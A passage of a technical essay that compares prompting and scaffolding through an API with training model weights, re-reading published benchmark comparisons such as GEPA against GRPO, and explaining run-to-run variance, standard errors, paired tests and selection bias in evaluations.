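Differences of 25 to 82 points are much larger than most measured access gaps. In the proxy-tuning experiments, the average gaps were about three points or less, though one dataset had a gap of nearly 14 points. The gap was negative in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 8B, where GEPA's prompts outscored GRPO training by about 6% on average over six tasks.

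These numbers come from different tasks and models. ARC-AGI-3 probably exaggerates the effect of scaffolds, because its games depend heavily on memory and ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up minimal to treat all providers alike. On a test of single short questions, keeping earlier reasoning would make little difference.

The spread between scaffolds shows how large b, the shortfall on the black-box side, can become. It also isn't an access gap, because someone who has the weights can use the better scaffold too. Suppose OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-6 Astra to play with the standard scaffold and raised its score from 62.7% to 80%. That would look like an access gap of 17 points, but an API customer who switched to the adapter would score 99.9% without fine-tuning.

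A good black-box score also puts a ceiling on the gap:

G ≤ highest possible score − best black-box score

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on these games with the adapter, so training could add at most about 0.1 points, apart from random variation between runs. Based on the standard score alone, the limit would be 37.3 points. An upper limit like this is one of the few things an API test can establish about a hidden model's access gap, and it is useful only when the black-box score is high. A low score leaves room for a large gap but doesn't show that one exists.

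The adapter depends on the provider, since customers can keep the hidden reasoning only while the API supports it. If OpenAI withdrew that feature from the API, its own staff would still have it.

### Where training the weights still helps

Agents still have much room to improve on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks performed through a browser, nearly all of which involved several applications. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the first half of 2026, took 175 steps on average and earned 43.9% of the available credit for partial progress, but it completed only 3.8% of the tasks. Newer models still struggle with some professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

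Small errors add up over a long task. If each of 175 steps succeeds independently 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the agent finishes 17% of tasks. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 84%. Reinforcement learning is well suited to making this improvement. A scaffold that caught and repaired nine out of ten errors would have the same effect, but it would need a way to recognise them, and office work often lacks a clear error signal like a failed compilation. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Hong compared prompting with training, so their low scores show where an access gap could be but not how large it is.

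Training can also help when a task uses an unfamiliar format that the user can't change. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, which helps to explain why they did badly when the standard scaffold removed it. An API customer has to adapt the scaffold to the model, but someone with the weights could instead train the model to write better notes when the scaffold keeps nothing else. Training could also help the complaints firm if its old software accepted only an unusual record format, although a few examples in the prompt might be enough.

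Repeated sampling takes the most attempts for skills that a model rarely shows. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an API user needs about 3,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, as well as a checker accurate enough to find it. The user has to repeat this process for each new question, whereas training can carry over what worked. If training raised the success rate on such questions to 50%, five attempts at each would give a 97% chance of at least one success. An API user can imitate this by pasting earlier successes into the prompt, but that works only if the model can pick up the skill from a few examples. If the model never succeeds, someone with the weights can still fine-tune it on correct solutions from elsewhere.

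## Direct comparisons, and what their averages hide

A true access gap can't be negative, but two papers report that methods that leave the weights unchanged beat training on average. Sun and colleagues found that Black-Box Tuning, which searches for prompt vectors without gradients, beat full fine-tuning by 5.0 points. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's text prompts beat GRPO training by 5.9 points. In each comparison, two tasks account for nearly all of the lead, or more than all of it, and training did worse than it could have.

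### Black-Box Tuning against full fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on seven datasets with 16 training examples per category, and averaged the results over three random draws of examples.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Black-Box Tuning | Black-Box Tuning's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 85.39 | 89.56 | +4.17 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 91.82 | 91.50 | −0.32 |
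| AG's News (four news topics) | 86.36 | 81.51 | −4.85 |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) | 97.98 | 87.80 | −10.18 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 77.35 | 75.51 | −1.84 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 54.64 | 83.83 | +29.19 |
| RTE (the same question as SNLI) | 58.60 | 77.62 | +19.02 |
| Average | 78.88 | 83.90 | +5.02 |

Black-Box Tuning's lead comes from SNLI and RTE, the two inference datasets. On the other five datasets, it trails by 2.6 points on average. The median of the seven differences is −0.3.

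On SNLI, RTE and MRPC, the search started from a prompt already trained with gradients on MNLI, a large public inference dataset. Full fine-tuning had far less data, with only the 48 examples from SNLI or the 32 from RTE. The gradient-free method owed its advantage to the earlier gradient training. When it started from random tokens on every dataset, its average was 73.01, or 5.9 points below full fine-tuning. A fairer test would have fine-tuned the model on MNLI first as well.

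The results table has no row for the MNLI prompt before the search, so it doesn't show how much the search added. Ordinary gradient training from the same starting prompt reached 77.13 on RTE, about the same as the search, but only 64.55 on SNLI. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient training overfits when it has so few examples.

Some of the gradient-based baselines were also weak. Training a soft prompt with gradients gave 68.2 on SST-2 and 61.0 on Yelp, while a hand-written template with no training scored 79.8 and 89.7. Because the trained prompt did worse than the template, these scores are weak evidence of what gradients can do. Sun and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training passes for every dataset. In another experiment, with 64 examples per category and different settings, the gradient-trained prompt was slightly behind the search on SST-2 and ahead of it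 on AG's News.

Full fine-tuning may have had room to improve too. When the researchers stopped training after development-set accuracy levelled off, it reached 87.8 on SST-2 and 88.4 on AG's News, about two points more than in the main results. The gain may be partly luck, but on SST-2 it would cut Black-Box Tuning's lead by more than half.

Now suppose that someone with the weights runs both methods on each dataset and keeps the better one. Their average is 86.4, which is 2.5 points above Black-Box Tuning alone, so the measured gap goes from −5.0 to +2.5 without a new experiment. (In practice they would have to choose on separate validation data, because picking the winner by test score also rewards luck.)

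Black-Box Tuning also needs grey-box access. The methods in the table closest to ordinary API use are the hand-written template, which averaged 62.56, and worked examples in the prompt, which averaged 59.36. Full fine-tuning beat the template by 16.3 points on average and by 57 on DBPedia. But nobody had tried to improve the templates, and RoBERTa, a model from 2019, was never trained to follow instructions. An API customer would probably lose much less than 16 points with a current model.

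### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on the open model Qwen3 8B, using the same six tasks as in their GPT-4.1 Mini experiments.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead over GRPO | GEPA's rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | +19.00 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | +2.73 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | +13.66 | 7,051 |
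| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | +5.19 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | −6.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | +0.69 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | +5.94 | 3,936 |

(The averages are as printed in the paper. The six GRPO scores actually average 48.97.)

GRPO had 24,000 rollouts on every task, about six times GEPA's average. HotpotQA and HoVer, which both involve retrieving documents, account for 93% of GEPA's lead summed over the six tasks. On the other four tasks, GEPA leads by an average of 0.65 points. On AIME, where each method made five attempts at each of 30 questions, GRPO got 57 answers right and GEPA got 48. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math amounts to less than one question.

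On the two retrieval tasks, GEPA's written feedback after each attempt listed the relevant documents that the system had still not found, whereas GRPO received only a score. GRPO also had to train the model with HotpotQA's incomplete starting prompt, which GEPA could rewrite.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends that readers of such comparisons separate three things: which behaviours a method can produce, how efficiently it finds them, and how much information it gets from feedback. GEPA's lead on HotpotQA is good evidence of efficient search with rich feedback, but it doesn't rule out that changing the weights could produce equally good search queries.

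GRPO's results suggest that its training did not get far. After 24,000 rollouts, the HotpotQA score had risen by one point and the IFBench score had fallen by one. The researchers had tuned the learning rate and two other settings by hand. They used LoRA for the main results, then tested whether it was the problem by training all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer. GEPA kept a similar lead, so LoRA is unlikely to explain the HoVer result, but the test covered only that task.

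GEPA's average lead over GRPO also depends on which version of GEPA is used. A variant that merges prompts from separate lines of the search averaged 52.40, about 3.5 points above GRPO. It scored 28.23 on IFBench, ten points below ordinary GEPA.

If the owner of the weights again keeps the better method for each task, the white-box average is 55.8 and the measured gap is +1.0, all of it from AIME. Even this is a low estimate, because the owner could also combine training with prompt improvement.

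### Training with better prompts

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) tested that combination. Agrawal is one of the lead authors, and the main model is again Qwen3 8B, but this time reinforcement learning beat GEPA by a wide margin.

| Task | Untrained (%) | GEPA (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Combined (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's output) | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 | 43.7 |
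| HoVer-hard (finding documents to check a claim) | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 22.9 |

The training runs were much longer than in the earlier paper. At 256 rollouts per step, the CodeIO run had used about 282,000 rollouts when it was scored at step 1,100, and the 300 steps on HoVer-hard used about 77,000. The starting prompts also explained the tasks properly. HoVer-hard differs from the HoVer test that Agrawal and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't isolate longer training as the reason for the reversal. Still, the two papers together show that prompts don't always beat reinforcement learning for this model.

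The combined method works in cycles. GEPA revises a set of four or eight prompts, and the model then trains for six steps, with its attempts at each question spread across those prompts. The trainer compares all the attempts at a question as one group, whichever prompt produced them. After the six steps, GEPA revises the prompts again to suit the changed model.

Running GEPA first and then training the model worked less well. When Tiwari and colleagues ran GEPA once and then trained the model with the best prompt held fixed, the model reached 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, about the same as with training alone. Giving GEPA a much larger budget before training did not help. They attribute this to the model eventually learning from training what the prompt had supplied.

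The opposite order, training the model and then optimizing its prompt, was more useful. In a separate evaluation on 221 HoVer-hard problems, the trained model scored 16.4%. Running GEPA on it raised this to 19.3%, and the combined method scored 21.2%. A researcher who trains a model and then tests it with the original prompt may therefore understate the white-box score by several points.

Better prompts can also give a model some successes to learn from during reinforcement learning when every attempt would otherwise fail. In one task, the model had to find a path through a network in which 25 branches led away from the start. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of 50 such problems in 16 attempts each. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps. With prompts from GEPA, whose feedback showed where each path went wrong, the model began earning rewards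 around step 50. *P^2O* (2026) describes a similar method, in which GEPA finds prompts for questions that the model keeps failing. This method beat GRPO alone on validation questions.

The results in the table can be read as access gaps of 13.5 points on CodeIO and 12.8 on HoVer-hard, or 11.2 and 9.6 if the white-box side could use only reinforcement learning. All four figures are probably too high, because GEPA ran once on the untrained model while the training runs used tens or hundreds of thousands of rollouts. A longer prompt search, or a trained prompt writer like the one Singhal and colleagues built, might have raised the black-box score.

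### Worked examples against fine-tuning

For an API customer with a small dataset, the obvious alternative to fine-tuning is to paste the examples into the prompt. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, measured accuracy on the same test questions with different numbers of examples.

| Number of examples | In the prompt (%) | Weight training with Adam (%) | LoRA (%) |
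| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 70.4 |
| 16 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| 32 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 89.8 |

With four examples, putting them in the prompt scored seven to ten points higher than the two methods that change the model's weights. With 32, all three methods were within a point of one another, and only the two that change the weights were still improving noticeably.

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, found the same pattern on harder tasks. They used Google's open Gemma 2 models on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that researchers chose in 2022 because language models did badly on it. They tried a third method as well, fine-tuning the model on prompts that contain worked examples and including such examples in the prompt at test time.

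| Data and method | 2B model (%) | 9B model (%) | 27B model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 examples, in the prompt | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| 30 examples, fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| 30 examples, both | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| About 150 examples, in the prompt | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| About 150 examples, fine-tuning | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| About 150 examples, both | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

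With 30 examples, fine-tuning the largest model looks two points worse than prompting it, but white-box fine-tuning combined with prompting scores 7.7 points higher than prompting alone. With about 150 examples, fine-tuning alone beats prompting by 8.4 points, and the combination beats it by 17.6.

These gaps would probably shrink with better prompts. The prompts contained examples but no instructions, so the models had to infer each task from the examples. An API customer would normally describe the task as well. The gap was also much smaller on eleven language tasks with 50 to 100 examples each, where the 27B model scored 82.5% with examples in the prompt, 82.6% with fine-tuning and 86.4% with both.

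Another problem with ordinary test questions is that a model may have seen them, or very similar ones, during its original training. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this by inventing languages. Each language has a grammar that builds strings by joining small pieces, such as "987" or "31", in permitted orders. They showed 18 open models correct strings, either in the prompt or through full fine-tuning, and then tested whether each model gave new correct strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

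Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, scores varied widely, and model families averaged from 0.59 to 0.78. When both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning usually scored higher and its lead grew as the number increased, although three of the 7-billion-parameter models did nearly as well with prompting alone. Prompting did worst when the language used tokens that were rare in the model's training data.

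Fine-tuning lost its advantage when the researchers changed the grammar between training and testing. Both methods then did about equally well, and both handled only the language closest to the original. If a user's future questions will differ from the training examples, results from test questions that match those examples may therefore overstate the benefit of having the weights.

The experiment also excluded a strength of prompting, because the models received no instructions. A customer who knew the grammar could have written its rules into the prompt.

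### How to read an average

Let d(j) be one method's lead on task j, and v(j) that task's share of the average, with the shares adding up to 1. The average lead is then

D = Σ v(j) d(j)

The leads come from the experiment, but the shares come from whoever chose the tasks. In Black-Box Tuning's results, each dataset has a share of one-seventh, so inference makes up two-sevenths of the total, or 29%. Suppose that inference instead makes up a share q of a user's work. Black-Box Tuning leads by 24.1 points on inference and trails by 2.6 on the rest, so

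D = 24.1q − 2.6(1 − q)

Black-Box Tuning's lead over full fine-tuning disappears when natural language inference makes up about 10% of a user's work (q ≈ 10%). Below that share, full fine-tuning would do better, even though Black-Box Tuning has the higher published average and even if its MNLI prompt counts as fair. GEPA still leads GRPO when the retrieval tasks get a smaller share, but its lead falls to 0.65 points if that share is zero.

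An average can also mix units. Six of the seven scores in Black-Box Tuning's table are accuracies, while the one for MRPC is an F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the fraction of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and R is the fraction of the true "yes" cases that it finds. About two-thirds of MRPC's sentence pairs do mean the same thing. A program that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 67% but an F1 of 80, because P would be two-thirds and R would be 1. No method in the table reaches 80. The 1.84-point difference on MRPC is therefore between two systems that both score below a program that ignores the sentences, and it isn't comparable to 1.84 points of accuracy.

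The size of a lead also depends on how much room is left for improvement. In Bornschein and colleagues' results with about 150 examples, the combined method beats prompting by 29.9 points on the 2B model, 22.1 on the 9B and 17.6 on the 27B. The lead shrinks because the larger models made fewer errors when prompted. The combined method removed 48%, 51% and 49% of those errors, so by this measure the benefit of access to the weights hardly changed with model size. Similarly, the ten-point difference on DBPedia means that Black-Box Tuning made six times as many mistakes as full fine-tuning, 12.2% against 2.0%. A business that pays for each mistake would care more about that ratio than about the ten points.

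The effort put into each method can decide which one wins a comparison. Ghosh and colleagues found that earlier studies comparing fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt disagreed partly for this reason. Some that favoured fine-tuning had compared models of different sizes or given the two methods different numbers of examples. Among those that favoured prompts, one trained for a single pass over the data and another for two to five. In their own experiment, they allowed up to 50 passes and took the best one for each run. They also chose the best number of times to repeat the examples in the prompt. They did not search widely over learning rates, so even their fine-tuning scores may be somewhat low.

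Finally, both sides of a comparison must be scored the same way. Tiwari and colleagues report 19.7% for reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard in one evaluation and 16.4% in another. The first score comes from the best checkpoint of a run, with four attempts per question, and the second from eight attempts on the test problems. The 3.3-point difference is about as large as the combined method's lead over reinforcement learning in the first evaluation.

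### Which tasks favour prompts and which favour training

Prompting works best when the model can already do the task but lacks a piece of information that fits in a few sentences, as in the HotpotQA experiment. It also works better when one instruction suits most of the questions, as Gao and colleagues found. When only a few dozen examples or fewer are available, putting them in the prompt usually matches or beats fine-tuning alone.

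Training has the advantage when the skill is hard to put into words. Tiwari and colleagues separated the effects of prompts and weights by testing each with and without the other. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly all of the rise from 20.0% to 47.2% came from the weights. Their custom model for this task was worse at following instructions, which may have made prompts look less useful than they are. But GRPO also beat GEPA on AIME with the ordinary Qwen3 8B. On CodeIO and HoVer-hard, both the weights and the prompts contributed.

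Board-game results suggest the same but are weaker evidence. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), the prompt search method GEPA raised the playing strength of Qwen3 8B, but the model still fell well short of a reference player called one_step. The paper concludes that improving the model's knowledge of the game requires changing its weights, but one prompt search that fell short can't establish that without a successful training run for comparison. The model's play also became less varied, which the better score doesn't show. Against one opponent, it played 96 different games out of 200 before the search and only six afterwards.

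Large numbers of examples and categories favour training as well. Full fine-tuning had its biggest lead over Black-Box Tuning on DBPedia, which has 14 categories, and Sun and colleagues note that fine-tuning does much better when there are many categories. The firm that sorts complaints has ten categories and a large archive. If it had only 30 sorted complaints, it would probably lose little by pasting them into a prompt and using an API. With thousands, and conventions that its staff can't fully explain, it should expect to lose more, and it would need to test an open model on its own complaints to find out roughly how much.

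## How much scores change from run to run

If the firm ran such a test twice, it would probably get two different scores. Two equally good methods will also differ by a point or two in most comparisons, and many of the gaps in the experiments so far are only a few points. A researcher has to know how much the scores could differ by chance to tell whether a small gap is real.

### Where the variation comes from

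| Source | What changes | What an API user can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test questions | Another sample might be easier or harder | Use more questions, and the same ones for every method |
| Tuning examples | Some examples teach more than others | Repeat with several draws |
| Seed of the search or training | The optimiser makes different random choices | Fix the seed in their own software, or try several |
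| Sampled outputs | The model draws its tokens at random | Average over repeated requests |
| Servers | Rounding errors differ, even at temperature 0 | Average over repeated requests |
| Prompt wording | Small changes in spacing or phrasing shift the answers | Keep the wording fixed, or average over several versions |
| Model graders | A model that marks answers makes mistakes | Keep the grader fixed and check it against people |
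| Changes to the model | The provider alters or replaces it | Use a fixed snapshot if there is one, and run all methods at the same time |

An API user has no control over the provider's servers or changes to the model, and only partial control over sampling. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and a random seed set on the user's computer has no effect on the provider's servers. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPLICE* that the seed in their prompt-search experiments fixed the order of the data but not the outputs of the models they called. Someone who runs an open model can keep the same weights for years and, with suitable software, reproduce its outputs exactly.

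Scores can vary widely from run to run. When Sun and colleagues added worked examples to a prompt for sorting news, accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 points across three draws of examples. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned one model 2,100 times, varying only the random seed, and got substantially different results. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counted any answer that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so slow responses when the provider was busy could lower a model's score.

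A grader can give consistent scores that are still biased, and only a comparison with human labels will show the bias. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on phone-assistant tasks that involve pictures, and used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. Grading the same attempts again changed the scores very little. But on 100 attempts that three people had also labelled, Claude passed 34%, while the majority vote of the three people passed 44%.

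Changes to the model are the hardest source of variation to detect. Customers knew about September's change to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only because OpenAI announced it. A customer comparing two methods can guard against unannounced changes by alternating requests between them, so that any change affects both. Rerunning a fixed set of control questions detects only large changes. If identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a change in the model would have to move the score by more than four points to stand out.

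### Identical runs of a coding agent

The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely token. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In the usual double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server handles several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The effect on any logit is tiny, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that choice.

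In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores change from run to run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works. They tested three open-weight models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developer recommends. They ran each of these 12 set-ups ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. They ran two of the models on their own machines and used the third, Devstral 2, through the API of its developer, Mistral.

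The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. This range somewhat overstates the noise, because the gap between the best and worst run grows with the number of runs. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The paper's summary reports standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, but this is true of only three of the six set-ups at that temperature. The other three had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5. The API was not clearly noisier at temperature 0, where Devstral 2, which was queried through an API, had standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.7, and the locally run models had 1.0 to 1.8.

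In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The model wrote the same first 93 tokens both times. At the 94th, its plan became to "search" for the class in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the "search" run, the agent looked only in the file where it expected to find the class, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the "check" run, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

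Temperature 0 also changes what the test measures. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, is Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for this kind of work. In a scaffold called R2E-Gym, at the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks and the original model solved 23.9%. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview solved 19.2% and the original solved 22.3%. A researcher who chose temperature 0 to reduce noise would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model worse. With ten runs per model in each comparison, neither difference is due to run-to-run noise.

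### Standard errors and paired differences

If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a score is how far it would typically move if the researcher drew the same number of new questions from the same source and ran the model once on each. At 50% accuracy, it is 5 percentage points for 100 questions, 2.2 for 500 and 1 for 2,500. The true accuracy lies within about two standard errors of the measured accuracy 95% of the time.

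The difference between two methods' scores carries the error of both, but some of that error cancels if the methods answer the same questions, because hard questions tend to lower both scores. Suppose method A gets 70% of 500 questions right and method B gets 74%. If we treat these as two separate tests, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 2.8 points and could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.16).

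Now suppose that the researcher compares the answers question by question. B is right and A wrong on 35 questions, A is right and B wrong on 15, and they agree on the other 450. Only the 50 disagreements carry information about which method is better. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for such data, computes

χ² = ( |35 − 15| − 1 )² / (35 + 15) = 7.2

Two equally good methods would produce a value this high less than 1% of the time. Pairing has halved the standard error to 1.4 points without changing the scores.

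Pairing helps less when the methods' results are less alike. For GEPA's gain of 0.079 on 500 new tasks, the figures in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* imply a standard error of about 0.014 with pairing and 0.018 without. Without pairing, the researchers would have needed about 800 tasks for the same precision.

A paired comparison requires both systems' results on every question, but most papers publish only averages. Readers comparing a prompt from one paper with a fine-tuned model from another therefore usually have to use the wider margin of error for unpaired scores.

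### More runs or more questions

A spread over repeated runs and a standard error from a finite test answer different questions. Rerunning a method on the same questions shows how much its score depends on sampling, servers and seeds, but it can't show whether those questions happened to suit the method. For n questions and T runs of each, Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of the average score into two parts:

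variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Here σ_b² measures how much the success rate differs between questions, and σ_w² measures how much the result on a single question varies between attempts. Running each question more times shrinks only the σ_w² term.

DeepSWE-preview's accuracy in R2E-Gym, 34.4% on 500 tasks, has a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run. The ten runs had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points because they all used the same tasks. These figures imply that about half of the variance comes from the choice of tasks. Averaging the ten runs cuts the standard error to 1.6 points, but more runs could not bring it below 1.5. Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler formula that divides by all nT attempts, as if every attempt were a new question. It would put the standard error at 0.7 points, which is much too small.

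Someone with a fixed budget should usually try more questions before repeating any. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 attempts each.

Scores also vary because each search can find a different prompt. Three GEPA runs on the deep-research agent, each with a different seed, produced prompts that gained 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112 on new tasks. The 95% interval for the 0.079 gain was 0.051 to 0.107, so both of the other gains fell outside it. The interval accounts for variation in the choice of tasks, but not for variation between searches.

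### A four-point lead over three data splits

With their spreads, the scores that Sun and colleagues reported for the film reviews in SST-2 are 89.56 ± 0.25 for Black-Box Tuning and 85.39 ± 2.84 for full fine-tuning. The figures after the ± are standard deviations over the three draws of training examples, or splits. The lead of 4.17 points looks large beside them, but three splits are very few. The standard error of the difference is

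√( 0.25²/3 + 2.84²/3 ) = 1.65 points

so t = 4.17/1.65 ≈ 2.5. Nearly all of the spread comes from the three fine-tuning scores, which leaves about two degrees of freedom. With so few, two equally good methods would show a difference this large about 13% of the time (p ≈ 0.13). The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −3 to +11 points.

Pairing the splits would barely help. The standard deviation of the three differences must lie between 2.59 and 3.09 points, whatever the individual scores were, and that puts p between 0.11 and 0.14. Two more splits with the same averages and spreads would have brought it down to about 0.03. (The 29-point lead on SNLI passes the same test, at p ≈ 0.01.)

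The ±0.25 also understates the uncertainty in Black-Box Tuning's accuracy on SST-2's film reviews. It is the spread over three splits that all used the same test reviews, so their scores would agree closely even if those reviews were unusually easy. With about 900 test reviews, the standard error is one point, four times that spread.

Fine-tuning on 32 reviews gave results that depended heavily on which reviews were used or on the random seed, while Black-Box Tuning gave nearly the same accuracy each time. This difference in spread may be more informative than the difference in averages, because a user with only one small set of examples might prefer the steadier method even if the two were equally good on average.

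### How many runs a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points, this comes to 8.8, so nine runs per method. A 1-point difference takes 36 runs, and a 5-point difference takes two. Bjarnason and colleagues get the same numbers. Their attempts used about 430,000 tokens each on average, so nine runs of 500 tasks for each of two methods would use nearly four billion tokens. Even then, the result would apply only to those 500 tasks.

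A single run can show a clear lead that isn't real. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks. On one of those tasks the difference was 0.300, because the other configuration had done unusually badly. The lead disappeared when the test was repeated.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated prompt searches, where too few runs tend to hide a real difference. Melcer and colleagues ran most of their searches 30 times, but ran the more demanding ones, which tested each new prompt on validation questions, only five times. They estimated that 30 runs gave a 79% chance of detecting an effect that is large by the usual statistical convention, and that five runs gave a 12% chance. A finding of no significant difference between two optimisers over five runs is therefore very weak evidence that they perform equally well.

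Ma and colleagues repeated their whole test and got standard deviations below 1.3 points, which they describe as well below the gaps between tiers of models. This variation is similar to what Bjarnason and colleagues found, but the gaps between models are larger. Scores ranged from 11.6% to 48.8%, so a spread of about one point doesn't matter much for most comparisons. It does matter for the top two models, Claude 4.5 Opus at 48.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 48.1%. With 258 scenarios, each of those scores also has a standard error of about three points.

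In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, almost 90% of results varied by less than one point over three runs. The exceptions were mostly on small tests. One test with 100 questions had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, while several large ones had 0.2 or less. The spread also differs between models. *EvoWeb* (2026) measured coding agents three times through the official Anthropic and OpenAI APIs. On its main score, Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 had about 0.025. Researchers therefore can't assume that the spread for one model or test applies to another, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it.

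### Selecting a lucky prompt

How far luck inflates a winning prompt's validation score depends on how many prompts compete and how many questions each one answers. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and that a researcher scores each on a separate sample of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to score about

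50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%

That score is about 9 points too high, and the search has not improved performance. The excess would be about 12.5 points with 100 prompts instead of 20, or about 3 points with 20 prompts and 1,000 questions for each.

Scoring every prompt on the same questions reduces the excess, because if those 100 questions are easy, all the scores rise together and no particular prompt is favored. The remaining excess comes from luck that differs between prompts. If two prompts' scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess shrinks to about 9.3 × √(1 − ρ) points, which is 4.7 when ρ is 0.75. The winner's score will still be too high or too low if the questions as a whole are unusually easy or hard.

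Acharya and colleagues measured how much scores varied between runs of their own optimiser, SPLICE. The task was to rate film reviews on a five-point scale, using Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

| | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting prompt | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| Chosen prompt | 59.9 | 56.3 |
| Gain | 5.9 | 0.1 |

The search raised the score by 5.9 points on the validation questions but by only about 0.1 on the test questions. The chosen prompt scored 3.6 points higher on validation than on test. The rest of the 5.8-point difference arose because the starting prompt scored lower on validation than on test. These figures come from one configuration on one task, and the paper reports real test gains elsewhere.

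Part of the problem is that SPLICE scores each prompt only once and keeps that score for as long as the prompt remains a candidate, so a prompt that scores well by luck keeps its advantage. Retesting the remaining prompts on new questions every round would remove that advantage, but chance would also affect each new score. Under the paper's worst-case formula, each prompt would need about 58,000 questions for 95% confidence that a round loses no more than one percentage point of true accuracy.

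The deep-research agent's GEPA search gained 0.202 on its 24 validation tasks but only 0.079 on new ones. The researchers attribute the drop to selecting a prompt on a small sample with a noisy grader. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised answers to training questions, which could also have explained the drop, but the prompt gained only 0.090 on those same questions, so the memorised answers had done little. The difference between the validation gain and the gain on new tasks also varied from 0.034 to 0.160 over the three searches, as one would expect if it were due to luck.

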